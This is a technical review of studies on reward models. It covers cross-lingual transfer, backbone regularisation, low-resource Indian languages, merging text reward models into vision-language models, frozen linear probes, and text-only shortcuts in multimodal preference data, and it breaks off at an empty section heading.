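In April 2024, Wu and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained in one language could improve a system that writes in another. For summarisation, they used human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and built on mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. For dialogue, they used human preferences in English, Spanish and Russian, and built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a reward model in each language and applied it in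 every language for that task. They used the reward model either to pick the best of 64 responses or to guide reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning did not work well for dialogue.

The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator preferred a system's output after reward optimisation to its output before. A rate of 50% means no improvement. For some languages, the evaluators were native or advanced speakers, who made 100 comparisons per language combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning.

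A reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the target language. On English dialogue, human evaluators gave the Spanish reward model a win rate of 71.4% and the English one 67.6%. On English summaries after reinforcement learning, the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 66.2% and the English one 61.4%. But on Spanish dialogue, the English reward model won only 52.0% of comparisons, while the Spanish one won 56.4%.

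These samples are too small to settle which reward model is better in any one case. With 100 comparisons, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and with 250 it is about 6. PaLM-2-L, a larger language model that Wu and colleagues used as a judge, put the English reward model ahead of the Spanish one on English dialogue, by 62.9% to 59.1%. The human results support the claim that a reward model trained in another language usually improves a system, but they don't show that it is better than one trained in the same language.

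English preference data may be better than the data in other languages, so any gain could come from the data rather than the backbone. The English summarisation set was the largest, with about 14,000 ratings against roughly 8,000 in each of the others. The full grid of results can be used to separate the two effects. The averages below, calculated from the published win rates, cover best-of-64 summarisation in the five non-English languages, with PaLM-2-L as the judge.

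| Language of the reward model's training data | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| The target language | 59.3% |
| Another non-English language | 59.6% |
| English | 64.7% |

On average, a reward model trained on another non-English language did as well as one trained on the target language. English data added about 5 points. The objection therefore explains why English was such a good source, but not why a Turkish reward model works in Russian.

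Wu and colleagues also compared borrowing a reward model with training a new one on preference data translated into the target language. Both approaches use the same human judgments. Borrowing had an average win rate of 58.8%, and translating had 57.5%.

They suggest that a mismatch between languages can protect against over-optimisation. A Spanish reward model may overrate certain Spanish words, which a system writing in Spanish can learn to overuse but one writing in English will rarely produce. As evidence, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another, a small difference in the predicted direction.

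The reward models might also be transferring a shortcut, such as a preference for length, that works in every language without any understanding of content. On the dialogue pairs, choosing by length was sometimes more accurate than the reward models. The models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies alone. Length therefore explains some of the transfer, but the models departed from the rule on more than a quarter of pairs.

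The reward models labelled summaries as good or bad with an average accuracy of 70.2% in their own language and 66.7% in others, yet they were just as useful in the other languages. A shift of all scores by the same amount could explain this, because it would move some summaries across the line between good and bad without changing which of 64 candidates ranks first. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that a language's share of the backbone's pretraining text did not predict how well its reward model worked in other languages, so more pretraining text in a language does not by itself make it a better source of preferences.

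### English preferences and their translations

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (October 2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues called English a lingua franca for reward modelling. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original, using two multilingual backbones, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. On translated versions of RewardBench, the English-trained models beat the target-language ones by an average of 4.8 points with Llama and 3.2 with Qwen.

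The table shows how many points accuracy changes when the English-trained model is used instead of the target-language one. The overall figures also include harder chat and safety.

| Test language | Llama, overall | Llama, chat | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, overall | Qwen, chat | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 | +3.2 | +6.1 | +3.2 |
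| Korean | +4.3 | +0.2 | +12.9 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −14.0 | +26.7 | +2.8 | −11.1 | +16.9 |

Most of the English-trained models' advantage comes from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. Without it, the average gain across both backbones falls from 4.0 points to about 1.5. Machine translation may have damaged the code and equations in the training pairs, which would put the target-language models at a disadvantage in this category. On Chinese chat, where that problem should matter less, the English-trained models scored 11 to 14 points lower. The experiment compares original English preferences with machine translations of them, so it can't show that English preferences are better than ones collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

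The advantage of training on English also nearly disappeared with a larger backbone. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the English-trained version was ahead by about 1 point in Italian, Korean and Chinese and behind by 1 point in Spanish. Among these larger models, the Spanish-trained one scored highest on the Chinese benchmark, with 73.2%. These results are still consistent with transfer across languages, but not with a special role for English.

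A reward model can also beat one trained in the target language and still be unreliable in that language. The English-trained Llama model scored 90.0% on the English benchmark, 79.3% on the Spanish one and 70.2% on the Chinese one. Translation errors in the benchmark could account for part of this drop, but a developer who relied on the English score would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy in Chinese.

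Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in each of the four languages. They generated four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained on those pairs with DPO. With the English reward model, the win rate against reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo rose by 9.5 points on average. That win rate was never more than 1.5 points below the one achieved with a target-language reward model. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the measured gains depend on how reliably it judges each language.

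### Preserving the backbone during reward training

To explain the English advantage, Hong and colleagues examined how reward training changes the backbone. They recorded the internal state for each version of passages that exist in all five languages. For each passage, they stacked the five states into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how much the states vary along different directions. The largest value's share of the total is 1 if all five states point the same way, and 0.2 if they are at right angles and equal in length.

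English reward training kept this share closest to the original backbone's. Korean training raised it the most, which means the states for different languages became more alike. Llama changed more than the other backbone, and its target-language reward models also lagged further behind its English one. Hong and colleagues conclude that reward training should preserve the backbone's representations.

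The models with the most similar states transferred worse, which seems to conflict with the idea that similar representations make transfer possible. The margin condition can resolve this conflict, because training that pushes all states together may also shrink the difference between good and bad responses. The singular-value measure can't show whether that happened, because it compares only translations of the same passage.

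Hong and colleagues also compared their backbones, Llama and Qwen, with two models pretrained mostly on English, OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B. The lengths of the token vectors differed clearly between English and other languages in the English-focused models, but were similar in Llama and Qwen. However, the published comparison covers only the token vectors. Building reward models on the English-focused backbones would have tested the pretraining explanation more directly.

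Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, developed a way to preserve the backbone. A new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort features that the backbone learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the original language-model head next to the reward head and train both on the same internal states. The combined loss is

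loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

The weight α sets the balance between the two. In the version that worked best overall, the text-generation loss trains the model to make the preferred response more probable. The internal states must then stay useful for both writing and scoring text, which leaves less room for features that only separate the training pairs.

Researchers trained reward models on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and tested them on held-out pairs from the training source and on two other preference datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

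| Method | Training pairs | Held-out pairs, same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Frozen backbone | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 training pairs, adding the text-generation loss improved results by about 1 point on data from the same source as the training data and by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. A model regularised with this loss and trained on only 40,000 pairs did better on both outside datasets than the standard model trained on 400,000. The method also reduced over-optimisation. In best-of-n tests with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, a separate gold reward model scored the regularised reward model's choices at about 1.5, compared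 with 0.5 for the standard model's.

The model with a frozen backbone, in which only the head learns, did worst on every test, so pretraining doesn't supply ready-made judgments that a head only has to read out. But freezing the backbone lowered the score by 8.3 points on data from the training source and by only 1.7 on MT-Bench, so much of what the standard model gained by adapting its backbone did not carry over to MT-Bench.

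None of these tests changed the language. The text-generation loss applies only to the preferred responses in the training data. If those are in English, the loss directly maintains the backbone's ability to write English, and any protection for Hindi or Korean would be a side effect.

### Languages with little text

The 2024 experiments on language transfer used only languages with a fair amount of text, and Wu and colleagues warned that transfer might work differently in other languages. Later benchmarks have only partly filled this gap. According to *Lost in Translation* (2026), none of M-RewardBench's 23 languages counts as low-resource, so the newer Skywork model's high average doesn't test the pretraining explanation on low-resource languages, where it is most likely to fail. For judges, Wijaya and Winata (2025) report in *mR3* that strong English performance does not generalise well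 to other languages.

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two scalar reward models in four Indian languages: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference datasets and checked the translations by hand. One of the models was the Llama-based Skywork model that Zhou and colleagues later studied. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 63%, and the average over all languages, datasets and models was 52.7%, barely above chance.

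In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The Skywork model scored the safe response well above the unsafe one in English and reasonably far above it in Hindi. In Bodo, it gave the unsafe response −2.45 and the safe one −3.64, so translation raised the unsafe response relative to the safe one by more than the English margin. In general, scores for safe and unsafe responses were clearly separate in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo.

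This failure both supports and limits the pretraining explanation. The same reward model, with the same preference training, worked in Hindi but not in Bodo. The most likely reason is that Hindi is well represented in the backbone's pretraining text and Bodo is not. Poorer translation into Bodo could also have contributed, despite the manual checks.

Ghosal and colleagues improved the results without retraining the reward models. Before the reward model scores an answer, their method, RELIC, prompts it with examples of good and bad responses in related languages that have more available text, such as Hindi and Bengali. A small retrieval model chooses the examples. On safety questions in Santali, RELIC raised the Skywork model's accuracy from 43.8% to 67.9%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 45.9%.

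Some of the improvement in Santali could come from the retrieval model itself telling good Santali responses from bad ones, rather than from better context helping the backbone use Santali it had already learned. The retrieval model is trained on labelled responses in the target language. It learns to pick examples that raise the reward model's score for responses labelled good and lower it for responses labelled bad. It then picks separate examples for each of the two responses in a test pair. Giving both responses the same examples would rule out this explanation.

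The second reward model in the study, a 3-billion-parameter model from the family Yang and colleagues developed, was trained to preserve its ability to generate text. It also stayed near chance, scoring 51.9% on the Santali safety questions and 53.2% on the Bodo ones. Without an unregularised version for comparison, it is unclear whether this training helped, but preserving a backbone's representations can't supply knowledge of a language the backbone never learned well.

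Language models that reward models help train show a similar pattern. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers nine language models trained with reinforcement learning in different languages. Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others, but less carried over to Swahili and Telugu, where training in the target language itself helped more.

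## The case that pretraining carries reward models from text to images

A vision-language model learns to connect images with words before it is trained on preferences. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and an adapter passes them to a language model, which processes them with the text. Supporters of the pretraining explanation argue that a preference learned from text, such as one for answers that match the facts in the prompt, should also apply when the facts are in a photograph. Developers would then need few or no image preference pairs.

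A preference learned from the typed-out restaurant bill should carry over to a photo of it if, as with languages, the difference between the model's states for the true and false answers points in a similar direction in both versions. Pretraining on images paired with text could produce this similarity.

*RoVRM* (2024) describes a visual reward model trained on text preferences before image preferences, because image preferences are scarce. Later experiments go further, using no additional training, a small final round of image training, or no human preferences in training.

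### Merging a text reward model with a vision-language model

In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built reward models for images without training them. They merged the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision with one of two text-only reward models, Tulu 2.5 and Tulu 3. All three descend from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so most weights in one have a counterpart in the others. The merged model takes its image encoder and adapter from the vision-language model and its reward head from the text model, and the layers they share mix weights from both.

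The simplest mixture is a weighted average:

θ(merged) = λ θ(vision) + (1 − λ) θ(reward).

Task arithmetic instead adds both models' changes to the weights of their common ancestor:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ[θ(vision) − θ(base)] + λ[θ(reward) − θ(base)].

(The paper's formula leaves out the first term, but changes alone do not make a working model.) Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in the vision-language model and 0.50 in the reward model. Averaging the last two models equally gives 0.53, which halves the change from vision training, while task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps 0.56.

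The models' weight changes can also conflict. One method, TIES, discards the smallest changes and, where the models moved a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the larger movement. Another, DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. The team also combined DARE with task arithmetic and with TIES.

They tested the merged models on VL-RewardBench, a set of about 1,250 image preference pairs covering general instructions, reasoning and hallucination (claims that the image does not support). The table gives overall accuracy.

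| Method | With Tulu 2.5 | With Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision as a judge | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9% | 43.0% |
| Text reward model given a description of the image | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Weighted average | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| TIES | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% | 65.4% |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4% | 63.2% |

The strongest baseline was a text reward model given Llama's description of the image. The best merged models beat it by 15.9 points with Tulu 2.5 and 19.3 with Tulu 3. Every baseline scored below chance, so these leads overstate how well the merged models did. The best merged models beat chance by 9.7 and 16.0 points.

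Results were less consistent when the merged models had to choose among eight answers to questions about text in images. A random choice was correct 48.2% of the time. Every model merged with Tulu 2.5 did better, scoring between 54.7% and 64.2%, but only one of the five merged with Tulu 3 did. The TIES version, which had the highest score on VL-RewardBench, chose a correct answer 28.3% of the time. Tulu 3 alone scored 27.4%, so the merged model seems to have kept Tulu 3's weakness on this task.

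Li and colleagues also used some labelled image data, 400 preference pairs, to choose λ and the share of changes to keep. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 46.5% to 58.0% across the settings they tried, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the pairs were little help in choosing between them. For task arithmetic with Tulu 2.5, λ = 0, which discards every change either model made to the shared layers, tied with λ = 1.

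### Training on text, then captions, then images

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained judges in three stages, using InternVL3.5 vision-language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters as backbones. In reinforcement learning, a judge earns one point for following the required format and one for choosing the response labeled as better.

The first stage uses only text. The judge learns the format from 40,000 examples with written explanations, then trains on 400,000 text preference pairs. The image encoder and adapter stay frozen.

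The second stage transfers this skill to images. GPT-5 writes captions for the images and videos in about 20,000 multimodal preference pairs, and the judge trains on the captions instead. The judge then writes several explanations for each pair. The team discards those that disagree with the majority verdict or break the format, and keeps the most confident of the rest. In the last step, called distillation, the model learns to produce the caption and that explanation from the image itself.

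In the third stage, the judge trains by reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter version performed on VL-RewardBench when the team left out parts of this process. The last column is the unweighted average of the three categories, so it is not comparable with the merged models' overall scores.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
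|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal pairs only | 57.2% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| All three stages | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 62.7% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Without caption training | 73.2% | 76.3% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Without distillation | 72.4% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Without the final multimodal stage | 70.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Text training contributed most, since removing it lowered the average score by 7.1 points. Within the transfer stage, removing caption training lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing distillation lowered it by 2.5 (2.6 in the paper's text). No run removed both, so the effect of the whole transfer stage is unknown. Each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.6-point drop could be noise.

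Wang and colleagues also compared 5,000 and 20,000 multimodal samples in the final stage. They report that 5,000 samples improved the model substantially and that adding more brought diminishing returns, but they give the results only in a plot, without exact values. The smaller run also followed a second stage that had used the labels from about 19,400 multimodal pairs, with captions in place of the pictures, so the model had learned from more than 5,000 judgments about images. The experiment therefore supports using fewer pictures in the last stage, but it doesn't show that a reward model can do without preferences about visual content.

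The comparison with multimodal-only training uses the same backbone, so the 9.3-point gain comes from the additional training. Pretraining could explain why text preferences help with images. But the experiment doesn't include a second backbone that connects images and words less well, so it can't show how much the gain depends on pretraining.

The full method also produced a judge whose strength varied by benchmark. It averaged 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, above the 73.4% of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, but scored 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, where Gemini scored 91.1%.

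### A linear head on a frozen backbone

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, isolated the backbone's contribution more directly. In October 2026 they reported reward models that used Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, with all its weights frozen. They trained only a linear head, known in this setting as a linear probe. Its score is

r = w · (average of h over the response's tokens),

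where h comes from one chosen layer of the backbone. For the smallest backbone, with 2 billion parameters, w contains just 2,048 numbers.

The probe learned to score a web caption above a corrupted copy of it. In one copy, "a red fence" becomes "a blue fence" and nothing else changes. Other copies have their sentences shuffled or end with part of another image's caption. Nobody labels these pairs, because the method assumes the original is better.

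Training on small caption edits teaches a model to tell accurate captions from inaccurate ones on the same topic. If the worse caption always comes from another image, a model can succeed by checking only whether the topic matches, and can give accurate and inaccurate captions on the same topic equal scores. One model trained with such unrelated captions reached 99% accuracy on its own task but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained backbone.

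With edited copies, the original captions don't have to be perfect. In the paper's simplified model, a share η of the originals is correct, and each edit turns a correct version into an incorrect one or the reverse. The loss is lowest when the correct version leads by

log(η / (1 − η)).

If 90% of the originals are correct, this lead is 2.2. It stays positive as long as more than half are correct.

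The choice of layer also mattered. For the 4-billion-parameter backbone, reading the state six layers below the top raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. That gain is probably inflated, because the team used labelled pairs from the same benchmark to choose the layer. On VL-RewardBench, which the team did not use to choose the layer, the same change raised accuracy from 65.9% to 68.0%. The method needs labelled preferences to choose a layer, though not for training. Choosing one of 36 layers conveys only about five bits of information, so the probe could not have learned much directly from the labels.

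In the best-known result, the 32-billion-parameter version beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Wang and colleagues' scores for Gemini 3 Pro are a more current comparison. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports results for Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data. Gemini's overall accuracy below is calculated from its category scores.

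| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Average of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen3-VL 32B with linear head | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

The frozen model beat GPT-4o on hallucination, which makes up 60% of the benchmark and closely resembles the factual edits the model was trained on. It trailed GPT-4o in the other two categories and scored below chance on general instructions. On a newer benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, it averaged 59.9%, about the same as GPT-4o's 59.7%. *MJ1* (2026) reports scores of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on that benchmark.

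### What a frozen backbone can prove

A linear head can only weight features that the backbone has already computed, so it can't process an image or compare it with a sentence on its own. If it ranks responses well, the backbone must have contained the information it uses before preference training. This is strong evidence for the first half of the pretraining explanation.

A probe's accuracy is also only a lower limit on what the backbone has learned, so a failed probe would not prove that the knowledge was missing. Some information may be in a form that a linear function can't extract. When Li and colleagues prompted the same 32-billion-parameter backbone to act as a judge, it scored 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 4.7 points above the probe.

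The explanation also requires ordinary preference training to use this information. Experiments with a frozen backbone can't test this, because ordinary training changes the backbone's weights and can reward shortcuts that don't depend on the image.

In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which preference training reduced a model's visual understanding. They studied reward models that score generated images against a text prompt, and tested visual understanding by asking which of two descriptions matched an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 89.4% before preference training. HPSv3, a reward model built on the same backbone with more than a million preference pairs, averaged 76.5%, although its accuracy on a standard preference dataset was about 10 points higher than the backbone's.

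Su and colleagues took the backbone's answers from its probability of saying "yes" but HPSv3's from a reward head, so this difference may explain some of the drop. Averaging the weights of their own smaller reward model with those of its original backbone did not restore visual understanding. Merging can combine skills from different models, as in the Llama experiments, but it doesn't reliably recover a skill that training has damaged.

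Training the backbone can still help. Using 15,000 labelled image preference pairs, Li and colleagues got 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench with a frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone and 68.6% when they trained the whole language model. With the same number of caption pairs, their probe on the frozen backbone reached 68.2%. How much training the backbone helps therefore depends on the preference data, and low accuracy with a frozen backbone can result from poor training pairs rather than missing knowledge.

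### Two heads with the same score

Li and colleagues also trained two probes on different parts of their caption data, dividing the pairs with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained one probe on the quarter of pairs where the edit lowered CLIP's score most, and the other on the quarter where the edit changed it least. Both probes used the same frozen 2-billion-parameter backbone.

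The probes nearly tied on the five chosen categories of Multimodal RewardBench, scoring 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. On reasoning, the order reversed, with scores of 63.4% and 56.8%. The 6.4-point hallucination gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the team trained each probe only once.

Since the backbone was identical, pretraining can't explain the difference. The training pairs determined which of the available features each probe used. Under a standard penalty on large weights, the best linear head is proportional to the average of

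(1 − p)(h(better) − h(worse)),

where p is again the probability of the correct order, so pairs that the head still gets wrong count most. If the training edits change only colours, this average mostly reflects colour errors, even if the backbone also represents numbers and positions. The team's optimiser doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the result is what the formula would lead one to expect.

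It is less clear which difference in the data caused the gap. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. The quarter of pairs whose edits affected CLIP least came entirely from this group, so the two sets differed in where the edits appeared as well as in how much they affected CLIP.

Reward models that tie on a benchmark can also differ in usefulness. Probes trained on edited captions nearly always ranked an original above a copy with one false detail, but they did not help a model choose the most truthful of 16 captions it had written. Li and colleagues then trained a probe on 3,462 pairs of the model's own outputs, labelled by automatic checks. Choosing captions with this probe cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, but the probe's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The caption labels and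 the final score came from the same automatic measure of absent objects, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

### Whether the models need to look

A judge may be able to score well on image pairs while making little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) retested six judges on VL-RewardBench with the images removed. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.0 points. GPT-4o, for example, dropped from 61.1% to 57.9%. The judges often preferred the more informative answer even when they could recognise, if asked directly, that it contradicted the image.

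A raw drop of three points understates the image's contribution if the judge was not far above chance to begin with. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this in a study of models answering questions about images. It measures the share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the image:

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

For GPT-4o's scores as a judge, this gives 7.9 / 11.1, or about 71%, so most of its advantage over guessing on these pairs came from the text. A reward model that learned to judge text well could therefore score higher on VL-RewardBench without getting better at using images.

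Of the three experiments, only the merging study tested this by removing the image. Without it, the Tulu 2.5 versions' accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell by 11 to 15 points overall and by 19 to 23 points on hallucination. All of these scores were below chance, so text alone can't explain the merged models' success on this benchmark. But on reasoning, removing the image changed accuracy by no more than about 4 points in either direction. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, the same models chose slightly better answers without the images. Merging transferred a preference for visually accurate answers on some tasks but did not make the models use images consistently.

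Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with descriptions written by GPT-5. The judge from the caption stage scored up to 75.5% with these descriptions, close to the final model's 75.9% with real images. This shows that a judge can reach that score when another model describes the images, but not that the images are unnecessary, because the descriptions contain visual information. Wang and colleagues did not report results with the images removed and not replaced.

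The frozen-backbone study also has no image-removal test. Its training task is open to the objection, because a caption that ends with text about another image can sound wrong even to a reader who can't see the picture. Li, Fan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that their probes respond to truth. The probes scored an original caption above a copy with one false detail at least 93% of the time. When an edit kept the caption true, the 2-billion-parameter probe scored the original higher only 51.2% of the time, so it was not simply penalising edited text. But false details may also be less plausible than true ones. The 8-billion-parameter probe scored the original higher only 29.1% of the time on these true edits, which suggests that it had some other bias.

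None of the three studies used an image-swap test, so it is unknown whether these reward models would change their ranking if the restaurant bill had no service charge.

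## The case that preference data and training method decide

A vision-language model that can read every line of a restaurant bill may still become a reward model that ignores the bill when it scores answers. Preference training changes a model only as much as is needed to fit the training pairs. If the worse answers in a dataset share some quirk of wording, the model can score the better answers well above them from the wording alone, and it then learns almost nothing about the image from those pairs.

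On this view, the backbone limits what a reward model can learn, but the preference data and training method determine what it does learn. Shortcuts in the text are easy to learn because a telltale phrase is in the response itself, while an image contains a lot of fine detail, most of it irrelevant to the question. If this is right, reward models built on the same backbone should differ widely in reliability when their preference data differ. Changing the data or the loss should also make a reward model more robust without changing its pretraining.

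### One backbone, three preference datasets

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different preference dataset. They started from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, added a linear head and froze the image encoder. VLFeedback has 79,000 instructions, each with four responses rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. POVID pairs 16,000 standard answers with copies that have false details inserted. RLHF-V pairs 5,000 model answers with versions that people corrected. All three datasets cover image descriptions and questions about images, and in all three the better response should be the more faithful one.

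The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from all three sources.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% out-of-distribution. The POVID model scored perfectly on its own source and below chance on RLHF-V. All the models had the same backbone, so pretraining can't explain why the VLFeedback model transferred so much better than the POVID one.

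The amount of data is not the main reason either. When the team cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, the trained model's average accuracy on the other two sources fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%, still far above the POVID model's 53.9%. The comparison with the RLHF-V model, which averaged 71.3%, is less clear because the smaller VLFeedback set may still contain more preference pairs. Each instruction has four responses, which can form six pairs, so 3,000 instructions may supply 18,000 pairs, more than three times as many as RLHF-V has.

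Next, the team removed the images, which lowered average accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source. The drop was 1.2 points with images removed from both training and testing, 1.4 with them removed only from training, and 2.8 with them removed only from testing. The reward models trained with images kept between 88% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy when tested without them. GPT-4o, as a judge on VL-RewardBench, kept about 71%.

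A small loss shows that the text was enough to rank these pairs. It doesn't prove that the models didn't use the images, because a model that used both would also lose little if either was enough on its own.

Length was one clue in the text. The better response was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would be right on only about a third of RLHF-V pairs, which may help explain the below-chance score. But text-only models remained accurate in-distribution after the team balanced the lengths, so the data contained other clues too. POVID's inserted details are often irrelevant to the question, so an answer such as "No, it lists only food and drink, and there is a vase of tulips on the table" would be easy to reject without seeing the bill.

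### Accuracy where the text-only model fails

To test whether the standard models relied on such clues, Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a second reward model from the same starting weights on the same pairs, but without images. This text-only model then ranks test pairs from another source, which splits them into pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong. SFD compares the standard model's accuracy on the two groups:

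SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

Across the six out-of-distribution tests, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend mostly on text-only shortcuts.

SFD is inflated by selection, because pairs that are hard for any model are overrepresented among those the text-only model gets wrong. Suppose neither the text-only model nor the standard model uses a shortcut. Out of 100 pairs, each ranks the same 36 easy ones correctly and guesses on the other 64, for an accuracy of 68%. The standard model then gets 52 of the 68 pairs that the text-only model gets right (76%) and 16 of the 32 that it gets wrong (50%). The difference gives an SFD of 26 points, even without shortcuts.

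If both models can only guess on hard pairs, shared difficulty can produce at most 26 points at this accuracy. The limits for the six published accuracies average about 25 points. Difficulty could therefore account for more than half of the reported 39.5 points, but not all of them. The rest requires errors that both models make systematically. Shortcuts are the obvious candidate, but wrong labels or biases from the models' shared starting weights would have the same effect. A useful control would split the pairs with a text-only model trained on a different dataset, which should identify many of the same hard pairs without sharing all the same shortcuts.

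### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues also used a text-only model to improve training. Two copies of the reward model train side by side, one with images and one without. If their losses on a pair are L and L(text), the pair's weight is

weight = L(text) / (L + L(text)),

and the copy with images trains on

loss = weight × L.

The optimiser holds the weight constant when computing the gradient. After training, the team discards the text-only copy, so the finished reward model needs no more computing resources to run than a standard one.

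Suppose the copy with images gives the correct answer about the bill a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. If the text-only copy gives it 0.27, the text-only loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.81. If the text-only copy gives it 0.95, the text-only loss is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.14. The pair that can't be judged from the text alone gets about six times as much weight, although the loss with images is the same for both.

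In theory, the weight tracks how much the image contributes. If each copy's loss equals the uncertainty that its inputs leave about the label, the weight is

1 / (2 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it settles the question.

With this change, average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and SFD fell in all six tests. Average in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Some loss is unsurprising, because the method reduces the weight of every pair that can be judged from the text alone, including pairs where one answer is incoherent or ignores the question.

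The reweighted models were also better at choosing answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded it. Reweighting improved the score for every combination of training dataset and benchmark. In some cases, selection by the standard model gave a lower score than no selection. On LLaVA-Bench, InternVL2-8B scored 73.3 with no selection, 69.6 with the standard model trained on POVID, and 73.8 with the reweighted one. On MM-Vet, it scored 43.4 with no selection, 39.9 with the standard model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with the reweighted one.

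The improvement with POVID is harder to explain. A text-only model ranks 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, so by the end of training few pairs can require the image to rank correctly. The weights may matter mainly early in training, before the text-only copy has learned to rank pairs from the text alone.

### Later evidence on visual shortcuts and damaged images

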